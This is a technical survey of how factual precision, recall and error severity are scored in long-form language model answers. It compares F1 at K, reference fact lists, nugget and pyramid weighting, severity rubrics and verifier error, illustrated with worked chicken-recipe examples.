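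The threshold of half the score is already established for F1 in classification. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) covers programs that assign labels, such as subject headings for medical articles. It proves that a program with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by assigning every label whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. Ordinary F1 is twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of labels assigned plus the number that truly apply. In F1 at K, the number of claims made replaces the number of labels assigned, and K replaces the number that truly apply. The result therefore carries over to F1 at K, except that somebody chose K, whereas the number of labels that truly apply is a fact about the data.

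Lipton and colleagues also proved that a program that can't tell its cases apart, and so gives each the same probability, maximises expected F1 by applying the label to every case, however rare the label is. They considered this undesirable, and their case study of 26,853 medical subject headings showed that it can lead a program to assign rare headings frequently when it has lost the information needed to predict them. F1 at K can similarly reward a model for adding claims it has little reason to believe. If each claim about an obscure person has a 10% chance of being true and K = 20, an answer with 20 claims has an expected score of 0.10, while one with 100 claims, about 90 of them false, has an expected score of about 0.17.

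A model in training may not follow these incentives, and a reward that includes recall usually has other terms too.

### Objections to K

Song and colleagues acknowledged that F1 at K favours longer outputs. They wrote that when a question needs only a brief reply, a model that keeps to the point scores lower if the other models in the pool add background material. In a likely example from their results, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 43.5% across six domains, against 56.0% for the June version. They attributed the drop to length, since the newer version wrote about 9 sentences per answer and the older one about 16.

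A single K for all questions in a domain is wrong for many of them. If K is 20, an answer that gives all five facts relevant to a question has a recall of only 0.25, while an answer that gives twenty of a hundred relevant facts has a recall of 1. Liu and colleagues object to K because it doesn't take the question into account.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used K = 32 for 250 questions generated from Wikipedia pages. It kept any question whose trial answer was at least four sentences long, so the same target could apply to both fairly narrow questions and broad ones. Its results for 2024 models, now outdated, also show how much information a single score can leave out.

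| Model | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.2% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57.0% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 84.9% | 75.8% |

The two Claude models tie, although Haiku made fewer errors and Sonnet gave more supported claims. Someone who wanted a model for medical leaflets would have good reason to prefer Haiku, and the F1 column would not help them find it. (The F1 figures are lower than the harmonic mean of the two columns beside them because Bang and colleagues computed the score for each answer before averaging.)

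Chen and colleagues don't use K. They call it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and argue that the median number of claims is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer ought to have. They also say it can produce a recall above 1, but this happens only without the cap, which VeriScore's formula includes. Instead of recall, they report the detail level, which is simply S, alongside precision. Reporting the two separately shows whether a model with lower precision has a higher detail level. Averaged over six benchmarks, the reasoning model QwQ 32B had lower precision than Qwen 2.5 32B, a comparable model without long reasoning (38.3% against 51.4%), but a higher detail level (27.3 against 21.9). DeepSeek R1 was behind DeepSeek V3 on both precision (44.7% against 55.0%) and detail level (27.0 against 30.7).

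The detail level has no target, so there is no risk of setting a bad one. C gets 5 and E gets 39, but the score doesn't show that 5 might be plenty. Adding any claim with even a slight chance of being true raises its expected value. It works as a description alongside precision for readers who can weigh the two themselves, but anyone who needs a single ranking or reward still has to decide how many errors one more true claim is worth.

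Amatya and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on K by scoring the same answers with values of K taken from different pools of models. On biographies, K ranged from 5 to 29. The lowest value came from a pool of twelve models, including five variants of the model that had been trained into giving one-word replies, and the highest came from a single model scored alone.

| Biographies from | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 29 |
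|---|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.347 |
| Untrained model | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| FLAME | 0.435 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| FAITH (one-word replies) | 0.164 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score moved by 0.11 although its answers were identical, which is several times the gap between that model and any of the methods that answered at length. F1 at K scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same K, and a paper that takes K from its own pool should publish the value.

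The order of the methods hardly changed, however, which seems to contradict the chicken example. The difference is that all the methods except FAITH wrote answers of similar length, about 23 to 30 claims per biography, so changing K moved their scores together. FAITH wrote less than one claim per biography, and raising K from 5 to 29 cut its score by four fifths, while the untrained model's score fell by a quarter. K matters most when answers differ greatly in length, which is also when a measure of recall is most needed.

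Small effects can depend on the choice of K even when models write at similar length. When Amatya and colleagues added one more training run to their pool, the median used as K rose from 20 to 23 on biographies and from 19 to 21 on general fact-seeking questions, and every score fell by 0.01 to 0.02. With the old K, the only statistically significant improvement, apart from an artefact of FAITH's one-word replies, was FactGRPO's on biographies after relevance filtering. It was no longer significant with the new K, so the one positive result depends on the decision to keep the old values. That decision was sensible because it prevented one run from changing all the others' scores, and they disclosed how the new values would have changed the results.

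### Checking answers against a list of facts

Instead of setting a target number, an evaluator can write at least an approximate list of the facts a good answer needs and count how many the answer covers. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) automate this in *Beyond Precision*. They consider targets like K "inherently brittle" because the number of facts needed depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants, and other models' behaviour is a poor guide to either.

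Their method first retrieves documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google Search for LongFact. A language model extracts short factual statements from the documents, and a clustering step merges duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how directly it helps to answer the question and how central it is to the topic, and the top-rated facts form the list. Recall is the share of the list that the answer covers, with or without extra weight for the higher-rated facts. An answer covers a fact only if a careful reader with nothing but the answer's claims would be confident that the fact is true. If the list gives a full date of birth, an answer that gives only the year doesn't cover it.

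Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 183 biographies and on 200 prompts from each of two other sets. The third set, LongForm, consists of prompts that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, with all facts counted equally.

| Prompts | Average facts on the list | Precision | Recall |
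|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact | 7.4 | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm | 10.2 | 20–33% | 4–9% |

They conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This was true of all six models on biographies and LongForm, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact.

On LongFact, list-based recall depended on more than answer length. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but the lowest precision. GPT-4o mini came within two points of that recall with about 38 claims per answer and had the highest precision. Recall at K could not have shown this, because it counts every supported claim equally, while list-based recall counts only claims that match facts on the list.

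The absolute figures need more caution. A recall of 5% on an eleven-fact list means that a typical biography covered about half a fact, which is hard to believe if the lists hold the most important facts about a person. Part of the explanation may be that the model extracting the facts was instructed to find "something unusual about the topic" and avoid general statements, so a biography that covers nationality, profession and best-known work might miss most of the list. The retrieved evidence also seems thin. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 8.0% on these biographies, whereas Chen and colleagues found 25.9% when they checked the same model on FActScore's 183 biography prompts with web search. If the passages support so few true claims, they are probably also a poor basis for a list of important facts. Jafari and colleagues note that missing or noisy evidence can distort recall.

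Liu and colleagues draw their lists of facts from other answers to the same question. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions. For the 649 taken from real conversations with chatbots, four leading models of the time each wrote an answer, and every claim that passed verification went on the list, which averaged about 71 facts. For the other 447, taken from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, the facts came from human answers with more than 35 upvotes and averaged about 64 per question. Among the twelve models they tested, the most precise did not necessarily have the highest recall, but larger models generally had higher precision and recall than smaller ones from the same family.

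Lists made this way still leave out any fact that none of the four models mentioned, so that fact can't earn credit, however important it is. Three of the four were closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the finding that closed models tend to have higher recall may partly reflect that the lists came mostly from closed models. The Reddit questions don't have this problem, but they rely on what a few popular commenters chose to include.

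A reference list also includes any mistakes the claim extractor made. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from model answers, and 12.7% were incomplete, about half of those because a condition was missing. If a fact were listed without its condition, answers would get credit for repeating something misleading. To fix this, Liu and colleagues have three language models flag incomplete facts and relations that the extractor missed, and then rewrite or add facts accordingly. Together, the models caught 89% of the incomplete facts that people had found.

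A good list for the chicken question would do something that no formula based on S and T can. Suppose the list consists of C's five claims, B covers all five, and A and E cover all but the temperature, which they get wrong.

| Answer | Precision | Recall on the list | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.974 |
| E | 0.975 | 0.8 | 0.879 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.869 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

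A and B now get different scores, because a wrong temperature counts as both a false claim and a missing fact. C no longer loses marks for being short, and both safe recipes rank above both dangerous ones. The score still has two faults. E beats A because its historical facts raise its precision, even though they aren't on the list. D comes last, although a cook can tell that it is missing something and look it up, whereas trusting A may lead to serving undercooked chicken.

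The result depends on the list being short. If the list held every true claim in both recipes, A and B would each cover 19 facts and tie again. A list of seven to eleven facts, like those of Jafari and colleagues, can be limited to the essentials, but then a good answer gets no credit for other useful facts. With a list of 71, the answer gets credit for those facts, but the safe temperature counts no more than the advice to let the meat rest unless someone also weights the facts by importance.

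## Weighing a critical error against trivial ones

Before giving some claims more weight than others, the designer of a score has to decide what the weights stand for. They can reflect whether a claim is vital, meaning that the question can't be properly answered without it, or its severity, meaning how much damage it would do if it were false. The safe temperature in a chicken recipe is important in both ways, and much of the research on importance doesn't separate the two.

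| False claim | Central to the question? | Severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken is safe from 54 °C. | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken is safe only from 84 °C. | Yes | No |
| Cooked chicken bones are safe for dogs. | No | Yes |
| The pop-up thermometer dates from the wrong year. | No | No |

Two errors about the same vital fact can differ in severity. A cook who aims for 84 °C gets dry meat, while one who aims for 54 °C may get *Salmonella*. A labeller can tell from the question alone that the temperature is vital, but severity depends on what the answer said and what is true, so a labeller can't judge it properly until the error has been found.

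### Vital and okay facts

Evaluators were already labelling central facts in 2003, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added definition questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" to its question-answering track. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, worked out the scoring in a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of answers. An assessor read all the answers to a question, listed the facts about the subject (TREC called them "nuggets"), and marked as vital those that a good definition must contain. The others, later labelled "okay", were optional.

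An answer lost points for leaving out a vital fact and for including text that matched nothing on the list. An okay fact neither gained nor lost anything. The final score was a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here R is the share of vital facts that the answer contains. P stands in for precision but measures only length, because assessors had found it unworkable to count every concept in an answer. Each listed fact in the answer, vital or okay, added 100 characters to the answer's length allowance. P was 1 if the answer stayed within its allowance, and otherwise it was the allowance divided by the answer's length. In 2003 β was 5, which heavily favoured recall. Voorhees called that value arbitrary, and the track used 3 in the next two years.

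This formula has no specific penalty for false claims. Recipe A's 54 °C would not match the vital fact about temperature and would use up some characters, so the score would be about the same as if the recipe had left the temperature out. The missing penalty mattered less at the time because systems returned passages from a collection of news articles instead of writing their own text.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, traced a different problem with the formula to the vital label. An answer without any vital facts has R = 0 and scores 0, however many okay facts it contains. Some questions had only one vital fact. For the question about the F-16 fighter, it was that the first F-16s were built in 1974, so an answer without that date scored 0. In 2004 the median score across all systems was zero on 41 of 64 questions, so the scores were little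 help in comparing systems on those questions.

### Counting votes for a fact

Their remedy came from research on summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, had several people summarise the same news articles and weighted each piece of content by how many summaries expressed it. In one set of four, every summary said that two Libyans had been accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that fact had a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that date had a weight of 3. Sorted by weight, the facts form a pyramid, with a few at the top that everybody mentions and many at the bottom that only one person mentions.

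A new summary's score is the total weight of its pieces of content divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of pieces could reach. A piece that no human summary expressed has a weight of 0 but still counts toward that number, so filler lowers the score. With only one human summary as the reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference. Nenkova and Passonneau found that reliable scores required at least five human summaries.

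Lin and Demner-Fushman kept TREC's lists of facts and asked nine more people to label each fact as vital or okay. They weighted each fact by the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for any fact in that question. Answers could then earn partial credit where a single vital fact had previously made the score all or nothing, and far fewer questions had a median score of zero.

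*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds its pyramid with models instead of people. It has GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, then splits the three answers into claims and merges the duplicates. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models made it, 3 if two did, and 2 if only one did. Weighted precision is the weight of an answer's true claims divided by the weight of all its claims. Weighted recall divides the same numerator by the weight of the whole merged list, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

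This works for true claims, but the published formulas don't define a weight for a false claim that no expert model made. If all three models say 74 °C, the claim "54 °C is safe" matches none of their claims. If its weight were 0, recipe A's most dangerous sentence would drop out of the calculation, and the recipe's weighted precision would be 1. To avoid this, a scorer would have to match claims by the point they address, so that the 54 °C claim takes the weight of the temperature claim it contradicts. The procedure also doesn't verify the three reference answers, so a misconception shared by all three models would get the highest weight.

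The evidence that these weights match human opinion is thin. Two people with undergraduate degrees rated models' answers to 50 questions, and Ning and colleagues report a correlation of 0.701 between the ratings and the weighted score (p = 0.036). A correlation of that size has that p-value when there are nine data points, and they tested nine models, so the correlation is probably across models, not questions. If so, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. They give no correlation for an unweighted score, so readers can't tell whether the weights helped.

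Their results also show that weighted precision still favours short answers. On LongFact, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model tested, had the highest weighted precision (0.908) and the lowest weighted recall.

### Falsifying one key fact

A direct way to test a metric is to make the most important fact in an answer wrong and see whether the score changes. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VITALERRORS, a dataset for this test built from 6,733 queries in six existing collections. About 3,000 are single-answer questions, such as who wrote a certain song, and the other 3,733 are open-ended, such as a request for somebody's biography.

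GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each query and then produced two altered versions, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. It was told to leave the rest unchanged. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified answer says Sioux instead of Apache, but later in the same sentence it still places him among the Chiricahua Apache. Some of the altered answers thus contradict themselves, which may make their errors easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

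The team's own metrics, called VITAL, add one step to the usual pipeline. After the extractor lists the claims, a model labels each as vital, okay or less important for the query. The model is told to ignore whether the claim is true, so a wrong answer to the question still counts as vital. Vital-only precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. A stricter measure flags the whole answer if any vital claim fails. Two matching recall measures use a list of facts that a model draws from source documents, and flag an answer if it omits any vital fact on the list.

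The figures below are percentages.

| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-answer questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital-only precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Answers with a failed vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Vital-only recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| **Open-ended questions** | | | |
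| FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Vital-only precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Answers with a failed vital claim | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Vital-only recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

On single-answer questions, getting the answer wrong lowered FActScore by only 6 points. This is about what the formula implies, since the answers averaged 22 claims, so one failed claim lowers the score by 4.5 points, and falsifying a fact often makes more than one claim false. Vital-only precision fell by 24 points because the answers had only about four or five vital claims each. When Wanner and colleagues plotted FActScore over the first few claims of each falsified answer, it started at around 60% and rose as they included the true background claims that followed.

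At least one vital claim failed in 45% of the unaltered answers and 90% of the falsified ones. Wanner and colleagues consider this kind of measure the best at telling good answers from damaged ones. But if it were used to flag answers in a pool with equal numbers of each, a third of the flagged answers would be unaltered. Some of those flags are surely correct, since GPT-4o makes mistakes of its own and nobody had checked its original answers. Others may occur because the source documents don't cover the claim. In the unaltered answers, vital claims failed more often than claims in general (27% against 17%), and the study doesn't establish why.

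Removing the key fact hardly changed any of the precision measures. The share of answers with a failed vital claim fell slightly, from 45.0% to 42.2%, so by that measure an answer that never names Geronimo's tribe looks slightly better than one that does. Only the recall measures reflected the loss, with vital-only recall on single-answer questions dropping from 52.4% to 27.5%.

All the effects are weaker on open-ended questions, mainly because so many claims count as vital. The labelling model marked about 11 of 29 claims as vital in an open-ended answer, compared with 4 of 22 in a single-answer one. Falsifying one of eleven vital claims changes the average much less than falsifying one of four. Wanner and colleagues point out that a biography has no obvious ranking of birthplace, occupation and achievements, so it isn't clear which fact GPT-4o should have falsified. Having eleven vital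 claims also creates more chances for one to fail, and more than half of the unaltered answers were already flagged.

The recall list has the same problem and another. It averaged about ten vital facts per open-ended query, drawn from the documents supplied with the query, but a good answer can leave out some of what those documents contain. As a result, 87% of the unaltered answers lacked at least one vital fact, which left little room for that figure to rise.

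The labels also depend on what else is in the answer. Wanner and colleagues show the labels for three versions of an answer about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". The claim that the song came out in 1987 goes from "less important" in the unaltered version to "okay" in the version without the songwriters' names, and the claim that the duo wrote it specifically for Whitney Houston goes from "okay" in the unaltered version to "vital" in the falsified one. The labelling model seems to rank claims partly against one another, so lesser points can get higher labels when an answer omits the main point.

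### Three remedies for the chicken recipes

Suppose four of A's twenty claims are vital: the safe temperature, how to measure it, keeping raw meat apart and chilling leftovers. B, C and E make the same four claims, except that E also gets the temperature wrong. D's three claims are too vague to be vital. One remedy gives vital claims a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. Another calculates precision over the vital claims alone. An all-or-nothing score fails any answer with a false vital claim, and a separate test can fail any answer that lacks one of the four.

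| Answer | Plain precision | Weighted 5 to 1 | Vital-only precision | No vital claim false | No vital claim false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: short, right temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Pass | Pass |
| B: wrong thermometer date | 0.95 | 0.972 | 1.0 | Pass | Pass |
| D: vague, no temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | Undefined | Pass | Fail |
| E: wrong temperature, padded | 0.975 | 0.911 | 0.75 | Fail | Fail |
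| A: wrong temperature | 0.95 | 0.861 | 0.75 | Fail | Fail |

Weighting ranks B above both dangerous recipes, which no choice of K could do. A's claims have a total weight of 36, and the false claim accounts for 5 of that, so A scores 31/36. The padding in E still helps, since it adds 20 to both the numerator and the denominator and raises the score to 51/56. A recipe with the wrong temperature would need 144 filler claims to match B's score.

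Raising the weight of vital claims helps less than one might expect. At a weight of 100, A would still score about 0.76, and no weight can bring it below 0.75, because A's three true vital claims gain weight along with the false one. They offset the false claim even though it could give a cook food poisoning. As the weight grows, the score approaches vital-only precision, the share of vital claims that are true. Padding an answer with trivial claims can't raise that score, and A and E tie at 0.75, but the score is undefined for D, which has no vital claims.

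Weighting also fails to encourage a model to include the vital claim. Let $S_w$ be the weight of an answer's supported claims and $T_w$ the weight of all its claims. Adding a claim of weight w that has probability p of being true raises the expected score when

$$\frac{S_w + pw}{T_w + w} > \frac{S_w}{T_w} \;\iff\; p > \frac{S_w}{T_w}$$

The weight cancels out of the inclusion threshold, which is still the answer's current score, and a larger weight only makes the gain or loss bigger. In the earlier example of a model that is 90% sure of the temperature and surer of two safe claims, stating the temperature lowered expected precision from 0.970 to 0.947. If the temperature claim has a weight of 5, stating it lowers the score to 0.920. Importance weights on precision therefore discourage a slightly unsure model from stating the fact that the cook needs.

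An all-or-nothing score on false vital claims has the same fault, but more severely. Each vital claim the model adds is another chance to fail, and an answer that leaves them all out, as D does, always passes. The test for omissions reverses this incentive. An answer without the temperature is then certain to fail, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the odds. Rewarding such guesses suits a quiz better than cooking advice, because a wrong cooking temperature is worse than none.

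The all-or-nothing score also gets stricter as the number of vital claims grows. If each vital claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with four passes 92% of the time and an answer with twenty passes 67% of the time. Real errors cluster in the same answers more than this assumes. With about four vital claims per answer and 73% of them supported, roughly three quarters of the unaltered single-answer replies in VITALERRORS would fail if errors were independent, but only 45% did. Still, pass rates on questions with four vital claims aren't comparable with pass rates on questions with twenty.

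### Grading errors by severity

All three remedies weight claims by how central they are. Fields where people bear the consequences of errors have tended to grade the errors by severity instead.

Translation researchers weight errors by severity using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types and severity levels. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators mark each error in a segment and call it major or minor. A major error adds 5 penalty points and most minor errors add 1. A minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a segment that bears no relation to the original gets 25. The penalties in a segment are summed, so correct words around an error don't reduce its effect on the score, though averaging over many segments does. An error is major if it could mislead the reader by significantly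 changing the meaning, or if it appears in a prominent part of the text, so the definition combines severity with centrality.

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations by Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, accounts for severity in its rubrics. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. An invented rubric for the chicken question could give 10 points for the right temperature, 5 for each of the other three vital claims, and −10 for any temperature that is too low. B and C would then score 25/25, or 1. A and E would each get 15 − 10 = 5 points, for a score of 0.2, and D would score 0.

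Padding adds nothing to the score under this scheme, and both safe recipes score far higher than both dangerous ones. D still ranks below A, because A's three useful claims outweigh its dangerous one. Whether that ranking is right depends on how likely the cook is to trust A. A larger penalty would reverse the order.

Signed points also change which claims are worth including. If a right statement earns g points, a wrong one costs l points and silence earns nothing, stating the claim raises the expected score when

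$$pg - (1-p)\,l > 0 \;\iff\; p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a correct temperature earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, a model should state the temperature if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty nine times the reward raises that threshold to 90%. The severity of the penalty can therefore directly set how sure a model should be before it includes a claim, which importance weights on precision can't do. The person who writes the rubric has to choose that threshold.

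GREEN (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a metric for machine-written chest X-ray reports, uses a simpler scheme. A language model compares each report with a radiologist's and classes the errors as clinically significant or insignificant. The score is the number of matching findings divided by the sum of matching findings and significant errors. Insignificant errors don't affect the score, and both missed and invented findings can count as errors. But a significant error counts for less in a report with many matching findings, so a long report on an otherwise healthy chest can partly offset a missed tumour.

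Some developers avoid a combined score and publish two rates. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave the share of factual claims with a major or minor error and the share of answers with at least one major error. The reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65% lower rate of false claims than its predecessor, o3, and 78% fewer answers with a major error. For the non-reasoning version, compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. These figures show that the two rates can fall by quite different amounts. In the five chicken recipes, 3 of the 88 claims are false, or 3.4%, but two of the five answers, or 40%, contain a major error that could make someone ill. A reader who saw only the first rate would have little idea of that risk.

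### Whether severity weights are justified

The argument for severity weights holds only if some errors do more damage than others in a way that a plain count misses, and if people can tell which errors are worse and agree reasonably well. Someone must then turn those judgements into numbers, and the evaluation must contain enough severe errors to make the numbers meaningful.

Some errors in a single answer clearly do more damage than others, as A and B show, but it is less clear that weighting errors matters when comparing models. A model that makes fewer errors overall probably makes fewer severe ones too, in which case a plain count would rank the models in the same order with less work. The GPT-5 figures suggest that the two rates don't rise and fall together, but they don't show a case where weighting changes the order. VITALERRORS can't show whether this happens either, because its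 errors were inserted on purpose.

The evidence on agreement comes mostly from TREC, where judges labelled how central each fact was. In the 2003 pilot, two assessors each wrote their own list of facts for every question, and the resulting rankings of the eight systems differed only in the order of two with nearly equal scores. When Lin and Demner-Fushman swapped in another assessor's labels, the new rankings correlated with the official ones at an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year. When the weights were based on all ten assessors' labels, the average correlation with each individual's ranking rose to 0.93 to 0.94. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor.

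Individual labels are much less stable than rankings. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) includes nine sets of labels for six facts about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. No fact was vital in all nine sets, and the one most often labelled vital, the place of the wedding, was vital in six. One assessor labelled the list twice at different times and called the couple's long courtship vital the first time but not the second. The assessors were told to work quickly, which may have made them less consistent. Scores based on one assessor's labels correlated with scores based on pooled weights at 0.987 when averaged over all 75 questions, but at 0.870 for single questions.

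So labels from one or two people may be good enough to rank systems over many questions, but a poor basis for judging one answer. A training reward judges one answer at a time, so the lower figure is more relevant there. However, none of these assessors judged harm. People might agree more about severity than about centrality, since whether a temperature is dangerous is less a matter of taste than whether a courtship belongs in a summary. Or they might agree less, because judging severity takes expert knowledge and the answer depends on the reader. Undercooked chicken, for example, is more dangerous to someone with a weak immune system than to a healthy adult.

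It is harder to decide who should set the weights. Counting votes avoids choosing one person, but Dang and Lin note that pooled weights represent no real user, only "a mythical average user". They propose scoring each answer separately against each assessor's labels and averaging the scores, so that each score reflects a real person's judgment. This gave almost the same results as pooling the weights. Votes also measure how often people or models mention a fact, so they can give little weight to a rare drug interaction that only a specialist would mention, even though it may be the most dangerous thing to get wrong.

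HealthBench relies on physicians to set its weights because they know what the errors lead to. Freitag and colleagues compared weights by how stable the ranking of translation systems remained when they resampled the test segments. That is a sensible statistical reason for choosing a weight, but it doesn't account for harm. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall in equal steps down the ranked list of claims, but left them out of their main metrics because the steps assume that every claim is strictly more important than the next, which is rarely true. They consider it an open question where the weights should come from, and say the answer would have to depend on what users want, and perhaps on the type of query.

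A developer that sets the weights for scoring its own models has an interest in the outcome. Publishing the number of errors at each severity level would let readers apply their own weights and check whether a ranking changes when a weight goes from 5 to 10.

Even good weights don't help if the test contains too few severe errors. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that with 50 definition questions, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few of the systems differed by that much. Detecting rare errors takes far larger samples. If one answer in a hundred has a critical error, a test of 250 answers, the number Ning and colleagues took from LongFact, has an 8% chance of containing none. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is 78%. Telling a model with a 1% rate from one with a 2% rate takes roughly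 2,300 answers from each, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

A heavy weight also makes a combined score noisier. Suppose a critical error carries a 25-point penalty and occurs in one answer in a thousand. It adds 0.025 points to the average penalty, but over 250 answers the standard error of that contribution is 0.05 points, twice the contribution itself. A model's score may then depend on whether the test happened to include the one question it gets dangerously wrong.

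Evaluators can choose questions on which severe errors are likely, such as safe temperatures and drug doses. This gives them more errors to count, but the resulting rate no longer describes ordinary use. Planting errors, as in VITALERRORS, tests whether a metric detects them but doesn't show how often models make them. For rare critical errors, reporting the error count and the number of answers checked is often more informative than a weighted average. Zero critical errors in 250 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or one dangerous recipe in 83.

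## How mistaken verdicts change the score

The scores in the preceding sections assume a perfect verifier. Real verifiers reject some true claims and accept some false ones, and an error rate that hardly changes the score under one formula can make another formula useless.

### False rejections and false acceptances

Suppose a verifier rejects a true claim with probability a and accepts a false one with probability b. If an answer's true precision is P, its expected measured precision is

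$$M = P(1-a) + (1-P)\,b = b + (1-a-b)\,P$$

If P = 0.9 and a = b = 0.1, M is 0.82. The verifier lowers the score by 0.09 by rejecting true claims and raises it by 0.01 by accepting false ones.

The factor 1 − a − b is known as Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with noisy rewards, uses it to measure how far a verifier is from random guessing. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss. Any true difference between two models shrinks by this factor, so with J = 0.8 a ten-point lead is measured as eight. Checking more claims can make up for this, but in this example it takes about 2.6 times as many independent claims to detect a small difference as it would with a perfect verifier.

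The better model still scores higher on average if a and b are the same for both models, but it may not if they differ. Suppose one model has a precision of 0.90 but paraphrases its sources, so the verifier rejects 15% of its true claims (a = 0.15). Another has a precision of 0.85 but copies its sources, so the verifier rejects only 5% (a = 0.05). If the verifier accepts 10% of false claims from both (b = 0.1), the measured precision is 0.775 for the first model and 0.823 for the second.

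Verifiers seem to favour claims that share wording with the source. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five verifiers on human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. All five tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source and to accept unsupported claims that shared many. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap.

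The two best verifiers, GPT-4 Turbo and a small open model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy have the same J, but their a and b can differ. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke accepted about 53% and rejected about 68%. At these rates, an answer with a true precision of 0.9 would score about 0.66 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.51 with Bespoke.

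When Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems, 26% of pairs got the wrong result with GPT-4 Turbo as the verifier, and 20% did with Bespoke. In these cases, the verifier either found a significant difference that the human labels didn't show or missed one that the labels did show. Neither verifier ranked a significantly worse system higher.

If a and b are known, the formula can be reversed to recover the true precision:

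$$P = \frac{M-b}{1-a-b}$$

Godbole and Jia tried this correction with Bespoke as the verifier, estimating the error rates on one system's claims and applying them to five others. It halved the average error on one of four datasets and increased it on the other three. A system that makes few errors provides few unsupported claims for estimating b, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimate. Adjusting the verifier's cut-off until it gave the right error rate for the first system instead reduced the average error on all four datasets.

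### The same mistakes under other formulas

The five chicken answers score as follows if the verifier gets 10% of verdicts wrong at random (a = b = 0.1). The last column gives the chance that every claim passes.

| Answer | Precision, perfect verifier | Precision, with mistakes | F1 at 20, perfect verifier | F1 at 20, with mistakes | All-or-nothing pass, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: short, right temperature | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 59% |
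| D: vague, no temperature | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 73% |
| E: wrong temperature, padded | 0.975 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.2% |
| A: wrong temperature | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.4% |
| B: wrong thermometer date | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.4% |

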